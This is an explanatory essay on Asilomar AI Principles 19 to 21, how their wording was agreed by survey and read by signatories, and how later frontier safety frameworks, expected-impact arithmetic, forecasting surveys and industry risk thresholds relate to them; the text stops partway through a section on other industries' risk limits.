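# The Asilomar Principles on AI Capability Limits and Catastrophic Risk, and the Capability Thresholds That Followed

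## What the 2017 principles said and how they were agreed

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements on how people should research, build and govern artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology, drew them up with its guests at a conference on 5–8 January 2017. They met at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in Pacific Grove, California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to agree safety rules for recombinant DNA. (A newer document with almost the same name, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, is unrelated.)

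Three of the 23 principles concern how capable AI might become and how much effort its dangers deserve. In 2023, the companies building the most capable models began to publish policies on much the same subject. In these policies, the companies describe dangerous abilities, commit to testing for them, and promise stronger protection once a model has them. The leaders of the first three companies to publish such policies were all at Asilomar. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, then also of OpenAI and later head of Anthropic, as speakers or panellists. How far their companies' policies carry out the principles depends first on the principles' wording, which is brief.

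### Principles 19, 20 and 21

All three come from the last part of the list, "Longer-term Issues", in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

Principle 19, the Capability Caution Principle, states that because there is "no consensus" about how capable AI can become, people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits". Someone can accept this without predicting that machines will ever match humans, as long as they don't confidently claim that machines never will.

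Principle 20, the Importance Principle, states that advanced AI could profoundly change the course of life on Earth, and that people should therefore plan for it and manage it with "commensurate care and resources". The change could be good or bad, but on this view its size calls for preparation either way.

Principle 21, the Risks Principle, deals only with harm, and its wording changes from "should" to "must". Those responsible for AI must plan for its risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and reduce them with efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over the possible outcomes. A 1% chance of 100,000 deaths therefore counts the same as 1,000 certain deaths, and an unlikely harm can deserve as much work as a likely one if it is large enough. In 2017, researchers who endorsed the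 principle already disagreed about whether this is the right measure.

The drafters did not define either kind of risk. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suggests in its template policy for AI developers that catastrophic risks are those that could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, though it notes that definitions vary. Existential risks are risks to humanity as a whole. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical study of the Asilomar process, describes them as those that "threaten humanity's long-term potential". Examples include extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. An accident that killed 5,000 people would be catastrophic by METR's definition but not existential.

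Upper limits were in dispute that winter because machines had just beaten top players at Go, a game people had long thought too subtle for them. Morris (2017), in *Google’s AlphaGo AI Runs the Table on Asia’s Go Champs*, reported while the conference was in session that an updated version of DeepMind's Go program had won all 60 online games it played against leading professionals. Its predecessor had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Experts still disagreed on whether human-level AI would ever come. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled fellows of the main American AI association in 2016, and a quarter of the 80 who replied said that superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, would never arrive (AI Impacts, *Etzioni 2016 survey*).

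### Drafting by survey

*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) describes the organisers' method. They compiled a long list of views from existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, then distilled it by looking for overlap. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended and signed, thought this was the main merit of the exercise. Stanford, the engineering association IEEE and the White House had each already published a list, and Lin called the new one "something like a meta-analysis" of such proposals (Conn, 2017, *Patrick Lin Interview*).

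Before the conference, the organisers surveyed invitees, who suggested improvements and further principles. The organisers then revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small breakout groups added several principles, reworded others, and in some cases produced competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all attendees on every version of each principle. The final list contained 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

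The mood varied between breakout groups. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) describes a lunch session spent rewording what the blogger considered mostly "generic platitudes", at a table where a Harvard philosophy professor calmly led everyone to an answer. The blogger's friends at other tables reported everything from eye-rolling to arguments that nearly ended in blows. Gizmodo also described the discussions as often contentious, and presented the 90% rule as a deliberately high bar set by the organisers.

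### What 90% support can establish

Ninety per cent support for principle 19 is striking because many of the researchers on the organisers' list of nearly 160 attendees had publicly doubted superintelligence. Etzioni was there, on a panel about whether and how human-level AI would come about. People with very different forecasts could probably all accept the principle because it didn't commit them to any forecast, so their support is hard to read as agreement about what would happen.

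The 90% figure is weaker evidence of agreement on the list as a whole, because the organisers reported the minimum support for each principle separately. If each tenth of the attendees had rejected a different principle, nobody would have accepted all 23, yet every principle would still have had at least 90% support. Nothing suggests that opinion divided this neatly, but the published figure does not rule it out.

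The vote is even weaker evidence that signatories agreed on what the principles meant. In interviews that the institute published afterwards, signatories interpreted the same principles differently. One signatory of principle 19 told Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, that safety researchers should assume AI will become maximally capable and prepare accordingly, while another agreed with the wording but worried that it would distract from nearer dangers. Lin supported principle 21 in general but was not sure what "commensurate" meant.

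The procedure probably encouraged loose wording. When two versions of a principle competed, the one acceptable to more camps had a better chance of reaching 90%, and loose wording is easier to accept than exact wording. At least one participant thought looseness was a good thing at that stage. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the institute's founders, told Gizmodo, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways". He was speaking of principle 1, which sets "beneficial intelligence" as the goal of research, but "commensurate" leaves at least as much room for interpretation.

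The 90% agreement was among guests the organisers had chosen. Blue and Hogan object that an invitation-only meeting of experts and industry figures left the public to receive principles that others had written. Their description of the survey is fair, whether or not one accepts their further argument that the process served to keep control of AI in the industry's hands. An attendee raised a related doubt on Slate Star Codex, writing that the conference made it common knowledge that everyone valued research on aligning AI with human goals, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

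After the conference, the institute published the principles online as an open letter. People who had not attended could sign the finished text, but could not choose between alternative versions. More than 1,500 people had signed by the end of January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). The count eventually reached 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, according to the State of California's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution in which the state legislature reproduced all 23 principles and declared its support for them as "guiding values".

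### The vocabulary of the later policies

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its most capable models, called frontier models. The three earliest detailed frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares them and finds the same parts in each.

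A threat model is a specific account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm, including who acts, with what help, and to what effect. For example, a person without specialist training might use a model's step-by-step advice to make and release a pathogen that kills thousands. All three frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. The companies also consider models that copy themselves and keep running without human help, and models that automate AI research.

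A developer uses the threat model to identify which AI ability would enable the harm, and bases the capability threshold on that ability. The threshold describes a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. METR's template gives the example of a model that can enable someone who is not a technical expert to develop, acquire or deploy a chemical or biological weapon. Setting such a threshold does not imply any upper limit on AI capabilities, so it is at least compatible with principle 19.

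Developers run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, to find out whether it has reached the threshold. In the pathogen case, a developer might ask the model hard laboratory questions or compare how far novices get with and without its help. Safeguards are the measures then used to reduce the risk. Some reduce misuse, such as filters that block dangerous answers, limits on who has access, and monitoring of how people use the model. Others protect the model from theft, because a thief who copies it can run it without the filters.

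### A test of operational form

A principle is in operational form, and can serve as a working rule, when it states four things: an observable condition, a required action, a named decision-maker, and a consequence if the action cannot be taken. The consequence is the easiest to forget. A company may promise strong filters for a dangerous model and then find that it cannot build them in time, and a rule that doesn't cover that case fails when people need it. METR's template has separate headings for accountability and for halting development and deployment, which correspond roughly to the third and fourth parts.

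The table sets an invented rule of this kind beside the nearest wording in principles 19 to 21.

| Part | An invented rule in operational form | Nearest wording from 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observable condition | In a set trial, novices with the model's help complete most of the steps towards a known pathogen | "no consensus"; "could represent a profound change" |
| Required action | Release the model only behind filters that block a stated share of test attacks | "commensurate care and resources"; "planning and mitigation efforts" |
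| Named decision-maker | The chief executive, on written advice from the head of safety | "we" |
| Consequence if the action cannot be taken | The model stays unreleased | None |

None of the four appears in the right-hand column. "No consensus" is a condition of a sort, but it describes the state of expert opinion, and the principles give no way to tell when a consensus has been reached. "Planning and mitigation efforts" sets no amount or standard, so a company with two people on the problem and a company with two thousand could both claim to comply. The subject of Principle 19 is "we", which might mean the attendees, the field or humanity. Principles 20 and 21 are in the passive voice and do not specify who should act.

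Principle 8 is more specific. Under it, an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should provide a satisfactory explanation that "a competent human authority" can audit. This sets a condition and a required action, and roughly identifies who would check it, but it still specifies no consequence. Courts already had procedures and people in charge of them, which may have made this principle easier to write. In January 2017 there was no comparable body to judge whether an AI system had become catastrophically dangerous, and no agreed test for such a body to use.

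The organisers did not set out to write rules. They hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals", as they wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Gizmodo reported that the list had no provision for enforcement or updates and that developers could violate it without consequences. Lin signed believing that the principles were ambitious, pointed in the right direction and would take work to clarify.

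Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, found principle 21 too vague, but even he did not ask for all four parts. *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017) gives his version with "more teeth". It describes machines that learn and plan at least as well as people do across many real-world domains, and would require those who build them to take "extraordinary care" and maintain good relations between research groups.

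## What follows from not assuming an upper limit on AI capability

Principle 19 covers what people may assume about AI, but not what they should do as a result. Some signatories and commentators read it as a warning against overconfidence, and others as advice to prepare for AI without limits. A developer could heed the warning by keeping an open mind, but following the advice could cost a great deal of money.

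### Two readings of the principle

On the weak reading of the principle, people should not be confident that AI will stop at some low level. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who signed the principles, read it this way in *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017). He thought people should assume neither that superhuman AI will arrive nor that some limit rules it out. He had seen exciting progress in AI stall before, so he did not predict that the current run would continue.

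Conn gave the strong reading in the Future of Life Institute's own commentary of February 2017. She wrote that until there is concrete evidence of what AI can achieve, it is "safer to assume that there are no upper limits" and to plan accordingly. Bill Hibbard, an AI safety researcher who declined to sign the principles because they asked for too little transparency, went further. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he took principles 19 and 20 to describe AI's "unlimited potential" and called the description correct.

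The belief that AI capability has no upper limit conflicts with the principle, because it is itself a strong assumption. Anders Sandberg wrote in a blog post, *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness*, that the principle "goes both ways" and that AI might turn out to have surprising weaknesses. Perhaps no problem-solving system can hold more than seven things in working memory at once, or perhaps manipulating people is too hard even for a very intelligent machine. Designers therefore shouldn't rely on one very capable AI to monitor another.

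The strong reading therefore makes sense only as a rule for planning. Planners act as though a dangerous capability could arrive, without believing it will. When they estimate the danger, they assume AI will be highly capable, but when they count on AI for help, they assume its capability will be low.

### The missing premise about costs

The strong reading does not follow from the weak one, even as a rule for planning. Suppose two officials agree that there is a 5% chance that AI will one day be able to design a new pathogen unaided. One wants to prepare now, and the other would rather spend the money on diseases that already exist. Neither has assumed a limit on AI capability, but they disagree about what preparation costs and what it would save.

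A simple model shows the missing premise. Preparing costs C, whether or not the capability arrives. If it arrives and nobody has prepared, the loss is L. For simplicity, we assume that preparation prevents the whole loss.

| | Capability arrives | Capability never arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | C | C |
| Do not prepare | L | 0 |

Let C be the loss from preparing, and L the loss if the capability arrives and no one has prepared. If the capability arrives with probability p, the expected loss from not preparing is p × L. Preparing is the better choice when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. With C = 1 and L = 100, the break-even probability is 1%. At a probability of 5%, the expected loss is 5 without preparation and 1 with it. At 0.5%, the expected loss without preparation is 0.5, so preparing is the worse choice.

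The weak reading now has some bearing on whether to prepare, because it limits how low p can go. Anyone who puts p below 1% is more than 99% sure that the capability will never arrive, and most people would call that a strong assumption. With these numbers, someone who accepts the weak reading should also prepare. But if preparation costs 30, the break-even probability rises to 30%. Someone who gives the capability a 20% chance has made no strong assumption about limits and still does better to wait. If preparation has its original cost but prevents only half the loss, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 2%.

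The 2017 commentary did not include a premise about costs, but *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) states one: "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". The paper gives no estimate of the ratio. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The argument justifies spending that much only if L is very large or p is well above 1%.

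### Does wrongly assuming the worst cost nothing?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was the signatory who wanted safety researchers to assume maximal capability, and he saw no such downside to doing so. He told Conn that cryptography researchers assume the worst case by default, and that if AI safety researchers do the same and turn out to be wrong, "we will still be in great shape".

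In the table, this is the case where people prepare and the capability never arrives. Its entry is C, and Yampolskiy's claim implies that C is zero. He may have meant only that nobody would have died, which is true in the model. But in *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (Conn, 2017) he also said of human-level AI that "it is impossible to over-prepare for it", which is true only if preparation is free or the possible loss is so large that no realistic cost matters.

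He probably had the size of the loss in mind. In the same interview, he said of principle 21 that an existential disaster has a large expected impact even if it is unlikely. If L is a million times C, preparation is justified at a probability as low as one in a million. That is a better argument than the claim that mistakes have no downside, though it depends on a disputable estimate of L. It also treats C as fixed, when preparing for a maximally capable AI would presumably cost far more than preparing for one somewhat better than today's.

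Cryptography is a favourable comparison for the case against assuming an upper limit, because caution there often takes little effort. A longer key, for example, needs only a little more computing time. But cryptographers also tend to state how strong an attacker they have in mind. Most ciphers in everyday use would fail against someone with unlimited computing power, so designers aim to withstand an enormous but finite amount of it. People planning safeguards for AI also need to state what level of capability they are planning for. If they assume the AI can do anything, they must assume every safeguard fails, and they have no way to choose between safeguards.

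### Reasons that other signatories gave

Stefano Ermon of Stanford University reached a similar conclusion from the poor record of forecasting. In *Stefano Ermon Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined the present, and that because prediction is so hard, "it's better to play it safe". Bad forecasts are a good reason to avoid confident beliefs about limits, but they don't show which course is safe. Forecasts also overestimate progress as well as underestimate it. Sandberg, who favoured planning for the worst, conceded that wild dreams about AI had rarely come true.

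Ermon's argument is strongest over long periods, because someone planning for 2060 has less to go on than someone planning a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts for 2025 with what happened. The median forecast was mostly right on tests related to AI research.

Two signatories from IBM had the benefits of AI in mind. Guruduth Banavar, then a vice president of its research division, said in *Guruduth Banavar Interview* (Conn, 2017) that he did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". This is a reason not to restrict AI, whereas the principle concerns what to believe about its limits. His colleague Francesca Rossi, in the Future of Life Institute's *Francesca Rossi Interview*, saw no upper limit to what AI could do when it augments human intelligence, the kind of AI she favoured. Her claim is narrower than the principle,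 which applies to all AI.

Banavar and Rossi both supported principle 19, but their reasons could count against the strong reading. If preparing for danger delays a system that would help doctors treat patients, the lost benefit is part of C. Someone who expects more good from advanced AI would therefore expect to lose more from some kinds of caution.

### Weld's objection

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the principles, accepted the wording of principle 19 but feared it would distract from nearer dangers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he said that as a scientist he opposed unjustified assumptions of any kind, but that the principle seemed to him to suggest superhuman general intelligence was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and about terrorists who might program an AI system to kill.

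The text does not support that interpretation, since the principle gives no date and is listed under "Longer-term Issues". But Weld attended the conference and reported that a number of participants did believe the danger was near, so he had reason to worry about how people would use the principle, whatever its wording.

In terms of C, his worry is that preparation costs more than it appears to. Skilled researchers and public attention are scarce, so effort spent on a speculative capability can't go toward harms already under way. If the work that costs 1 in the example could instead have prevented 10 units of nearer harm, its real cost is 10, and the break-even probability rises from 1% to 10%. A planner who ignores other uses of the same resources will prepare too readily for remote possibilities.

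Weld also doubted that intelligence was the right thing to watch. He compared Knight Capital's automated trading system with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The trading system was much less intelligent, but it lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo could not hurt anyone. He thought the immediate risk depends more on a system's autonomy, meaning how much power it has to act and what constrains it.

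The best reply is that the same work can often serve both purposes. Bengio and colleagues argued that addressing present and emerging risks is "not a question of either/or", because the two often share mechanisms and solutions. Weld's example of the terrorist supports this. An AI system could help someone kill on a large scale long before it surpassed people at everything, and principle 19 applies as much to capabilities slightly above today's as to remote ones. Researchers who test whether a model helps novices make a weapon are working on the danger that Weld thought more urgent.

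The reply is less convincing on jobs. A test for weapons knowledge does not help someone whose work a machine has taken over, and on jobs the two causes do compete for money and political attention. The reply also does not answer the Knight Capital case, which calls for controls on what automated systems may do, however simple they are. Weld's objection is therefore a serious argument about how much to spend and on what. It gives no reason to assume that AI will stop improving, and he did not offer it as one. He applauded research into the problems of general AI and wanted some people to pursue it.

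### How expectations have fared

Most large surveys of AI researchers have asked when machines will match people, rather than whether they ever will. A late predicted date is at most an indirect sign that a researcher expects a limit. The surveys do show how much researchers' expectations can change.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in mid-2016 about when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In aggregate, respondents gave it a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. Opinions varied widely. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expected it in 30 years, while those with a first degree from North America expected it in 74.

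*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) reported a similar survey from 2019, with a slightly looser definition that required machines to manage "every or almost every task". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) repeated the 2016 question on a larger scale.

| Survey year | Respondents | Even chance of human-level AI by |
| --- | --- | --- |
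| 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | 2061 |
| 2019 | AI and machine-learning researchers | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 |

For six years the date hardly moved, and researchers came to expect 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey to take longer than they had first thought. The date then moved 13 years earlier between two surveys little more than a year apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two. The wording of the question mattered even more. In 2023, researchers who were asked when the chance would reach a given level put even odds 17 years away, while those who were asked for the chance by a given year put them 34 years away.

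Experts still had no consensus in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a comparable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happened, the median date was 2050. The other 20% includes the possibility that AI stalls and the possibility that the panel keeps disagreeing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that prediction markets and forecasts based on computing power centred on the 2030s. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers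 in 2025 and found that they disagreed even on basic questions of timing. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies.

Some forecasts of particular abilities soon looked too low. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

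Progress in mathematics was more surprising. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, without further human input. The date by which respondents gave this a 50% chance was slightly later than their date for high-level machine intelligence, and so no earlier than 2047. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because he guided the search, the proof did not meet the survey's condition, but it came more than 20 years before the forecast date.

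Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, rose almost as abruptly. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That model could use tools, which may account for part of the rise.

A score of 74.2% refutes the belief that AI could never get most of such questions right. No exam can show that AI has no higher limit, because scores stop at 100%, and as models approach full marks, the exam stops distinguishing a good model from a much better one. A score that stopped rising would also be hard to interpret, since the remaining questions might contain errors or the testers might be using the model badly. Exams also reveal little about whether a model can run a laboratory procedure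 or pursue a plan for weeks. Such results can overturn a confident belief in a low limit, which is all that the weak reading requires, but they do not settle how much to spend on preparation.

### What a policy would need

Developers who cannot assume an upper limit on AI capability need to measure each new model, because testing one model before release reveals little about the next. Measurement also makes preparation cheaper. Bengio and colleagues recommended policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress is slow. Under such a policy, people pay for expensive safeguards only if the capabilities that require them are approaching.

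In the earlier model, let L be 100 again and suppose that full safeguards cost 5. Installing them at once is worthwhile only if the probability p that the capability arrives is above 5%. Now suppose that regular testing costs 0.1 and gives enough warning to install the safeguards in time. A planner who tests first always pays 0.1 but pays the 5 only if the capability arrives, so the plan is worthwhile when 100p is greater than 0.1 + 5p. This lowers the break-even probability from 5% to about 0.1%. People who disagree sharply about the limits of AI can accept this policy, because those who expect AI to stall expect to pay only for the testing.

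The benefit depends on the warning coming in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that, within the next few years, six years' worth of AI progress would happen in two. Generalist forecasters with strong records gave 8%. At that speed, a yearly test would have to cover three times as much change, so developers should schedule tests by how much their models have improved as well as by date. Tests can also miss some of a model's abilities, which is why Bengio and colleagues wanted large safety margins.

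A policy also needs levels above the present one. If its highest level describes what today's best model can do, the company has planned for nothing beyond it, and in practice has assumed a limit. Each higher level needs a test hard enough to detect it, even if the developer must leave some details undefined for now. A 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, observed that most tests used tasks much easier than those needed to cause a catastrophe. An easy test is reassuring as long as models fail it, but once they pass, it can't show how close they are to being dangerous. The paper proposed adding "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests anyone could run. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon.

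Finally, a developer should not leave out a dangerous capability merely because it seems implausible. In the example with regular testing, leaving it out would be sound only if its probability were below about 0.1%, and the survey record gives little reason to trust anyone's intuition to that degree. Sandberg allowed that people can rationally ignore a risk if they have good reasons to think it sufficiently unlikely. Neither uncertainty nor general scepticism about AI is such a reason, though a proof that the task is physically impossible would be.

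Developers can avoid assuming an upper limit on AI capability without testing for everything imaginable. A hundred tests at 0.1 each would cost 10, twice as much as the safeguards in the example. A developer can reasonably skip a test because the possible harm is small or the test is too expensive for what it would reveal, and can publish that reason for others to check.

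## What it means for planning to be commensurate with expected impact

The formula for expected impact, the measure in principle 21, uses p for the probability of each possible harm and L for the loss it would cause:

expected impact = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + (p₃ × L₃) + …

Suppose an AI model creates a 10% chance of an accident that kills 100 people, a 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a million. Multiplying each probability by its death toll gives 10, 100 and 10, so the expected impact is 120 deaths. The attack accounts for most of that, even though the accident is more likely and the pandemic would kill more people.

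### What should grow with the risk

Principle 21 requires "planning and mitigation efforts" to be commensurate with this total. Patrick Lin, the philosopher who signed while unsure what "commensurate" meant, asked Conn whether it referred to the probability, the level of damage or the expected utility, which is calculated like expected impact but can also count benefits. He warned that these might lead to different conclusions, and in the example they do. The accident ranks first by probability, the pandemic by damage, and the attack by expected impact.

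The principle also doesn't specify what should grow with expected impact. A risk with ten times the expected impact of another might deserve ten times as many researchers, ten times as much money, or safeguards ten times as strict. If a filter blocks 90% of attempts to get weapons advice from a model, and the expected impact of those attempts rises tenfold, the filter must block 99% of them to leave the same harm as before. Engineers might achieve that with an extra week of work, or fail to achieve it even with ten times the budget.

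A company that scales its safety budget with the risk knows what it is spending but not how much danger remains. If it scales the strictness of its safeguards instead, it knows how much danger remains but can't tell in advance what the safeguards will cost. Scaling strictness seems the better reading of a principle about reducing risks, since the people exposed to a risk care about the harm that reaches them. But outsiders can check a budget more easily, which may be why Bengio and colleagues asked companies to spend a set share of their research budgets on safety.

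The Importance Principle also calls for "commensurate" care, but provides even less to measure it against. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Conn (2017), in *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History*, that any society-changing technology could replace AI in the principle. He listed the steam engine, social media, the internet and fire, and thought people had failed to plan well for the last three. This generality isn't much of a fault, because a rule of proportion should also cover steam engines and require a different level of care for them. But Walsh's remark shows that no one can use the principle to decide how much care AI needs without first estimating AI's impact.

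### Very small chances of very large losses

Lin also worried that large numbers would "break the formula every time" in an expected-utility calculation. His example was a risk to everyone in the world with a probability of 0.000001%.

Planning in proportion to expected impact still works with Lin's own figure. A 0.000001% chance, or one in 100 million, that all 8 billion people die gives 80 expected deaths. A 10% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is worse, because it gives 100. A government willing to pay $10 million to prevent one expected death would pay at most $800 million to eliminate Lin's risk, the same as for any other danger with 80 expected deaths. If only people alive today count, the loss can't exceed 8 billion deaths, so a small enough probability always makes the expected loss small.

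The answers become alarming once the loss includes future generations. Suppose extinction would also prevent 100 trillion people from living, and that each of them counts as much as someone alive now. Lin's risk then carries an expected loss of a million lives, and even a risk of one in 100 billion carries an expected loss of 1,000. Nobody knows how long humanity might last, so a planner can make almost any probability matter by assuming a large enough future population.

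Principle 21 does not settle whether expected impact should include the effect on future generations, although a definition of existential risk based on humanity's "long-term potential" suggests that it should. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the value of future generations among the "thorny normative judgments" that anyone who sets a limit on AI risk has to make.

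Roman Yampolskiy used the same multiplication to reach the opposite conclusion, that even an unlikely existential disaster has a large expected impact. At a probability of 1%, the expected loss is 80 million deaths, counting only people alive today. He and Lin therefore disagree less about the formula than their remarks suggest. Much depends on whether the probability is closer to one in a hundred or one in 100 million.

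Bart Selman was "quite certain" that the probability of a very bad outcome is "not zero", and he thought even a small probability deserved serious work from at least part of the research community. That premise is weak, since Lin's figure isn't zero either. But the work Selman asked for is cheap. If preventing one expected death is worth $10 million, a research group that costs $50 million a year justifies its cost by preventing five expected deaths a year. If Lin's probability is a yearly one, that means removing only a sixteenth of the risk.

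Huw Price (2023) argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that "the more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it needs to be" before people can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher who helped to run two Cambridge centres that study such risks, was criticising an editorial in *Nature* that had dismissed talk of AI doomsday as fearmongering. Under his rule, the heavier burden of proof falls on people who want to set aside a warning of catastrophe, because they must show that the catastrophe is extremely improbable, while those who give the warning need to show only that it isn't.

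Price based a rough estimate on commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year. That is about one accident per 10 million flights, which he offered as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. Lin's risk is ten times smaller, but it may still be too large to ignore because Price's figure is only an upper bound.

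A planner who kept expected deaths constant would accept only a far lower probability. If an air accident kills 100 people, a risk of one in 10 million amounts to 0.00001 expected deaths per flight. An event that kills 8 billion people matches that only at a probability of about one in 800 trillion, which is too small for anyone to estimate. Price also did not specify the unit. Aviation risk is measured per flight, but AI risk might be measured per model, per year, or over all time.

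Price's other example, the space shuttle *Challenger*, suggests a better reason than Lin's to distrust the formula. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put the risk at about 1 in 100. People in one organisation differed by a factor of 1,000 about a machine they had already flown. An error of that size would turn Lin's 80 expected deaths into 80,000, even without counting future generations.

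### Risks that effort can reduce

Nate Soares told Conn that attention "shouldn't actually be proportional to the risks' expected impact". He thought it should depend on how useful the attention is likely to be, so a smaller risk sometimes deserves more work than a larger one on which nobody can make progress.

Suppose one risk has an expected impact of 1,000 deaths, and a unit of effort can reduce it by 1%. Another has an expected impact of 100 deaths, and the same effort can reduce it by 50%. That effort would prevent 10 expected deaths if applied to the larger risk and 50 if applied to the smaller. Yet planning in proportion to expected impact would mean giving the larger risk ten times as much attention.

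The difference narrows as effort grows. Suppose there are 11 units of effort to divide between the two risks, and each unit removes either 1% of what remains of the larger risk or 50% of what remains of the smaller.

| Rule for sharing 11 units | Units for the larger risk | Units for the smaller risk | Expected deaths prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to expected impact | 10 | 1 | 146 |
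| Each unit where it prevents most | 8 | 3 | 165 |

The first three units of effort spent on the smaller risk prevent 50, 25 and 12.5 expected deaths. A fourth would prevent only about 6, so the remaining units should go to the larger risk. Soares's correction matters most when effort is scarce, because when there is plenty, most of it still goes to a large risk that is hard to reduce.

Soares's rule requires planners to estimate how useful work on a risk would be, which may be even harder than estimating the risk's probability. A risk can look hopeless because nobody has worked on it yet, and some early research is worth doing just to find out whether it is. Planners who follow the rule should count what they would learn as part of the work's usefulness.

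The objection also has less force for a company that creates the risk itself. Unlike people facing an asteroid, a developer can avoid the danger of releasing a model by not releasing it, though this means losing the benefits. Soares thought that people should avoid actions with appreciable existential risks whenever possible, and that many ways of building superhuman AI, including the default ones, carried such risks. He noted that the principle states neither claim explicitly.

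His proposed replacement, with "more teeth", starts from a version of the second claim. He warns that building machines that match people at learning and planning, "if mishandled, poses enormous global accident risks", and therefore requires extraordinary care. In his version, good relations between research groups matter so that nobody feels pressed to hurry or cut corners on safety.

Soares's version gives developers a clearer picture of what to worry about. It drops "commensurate" and "expected impact" without substituting his own test of usefulness, so it gives no more help with how much to spend. It also mentions only accidents, leaving out deliberate misuse, which features prominently in the companies' later policies.

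### Limits on risk in other industries

Many regulators of dangerous industries decide how strict safeguards should be by using risk thresholds, which are limits on the probability and size of harm. Koessler and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

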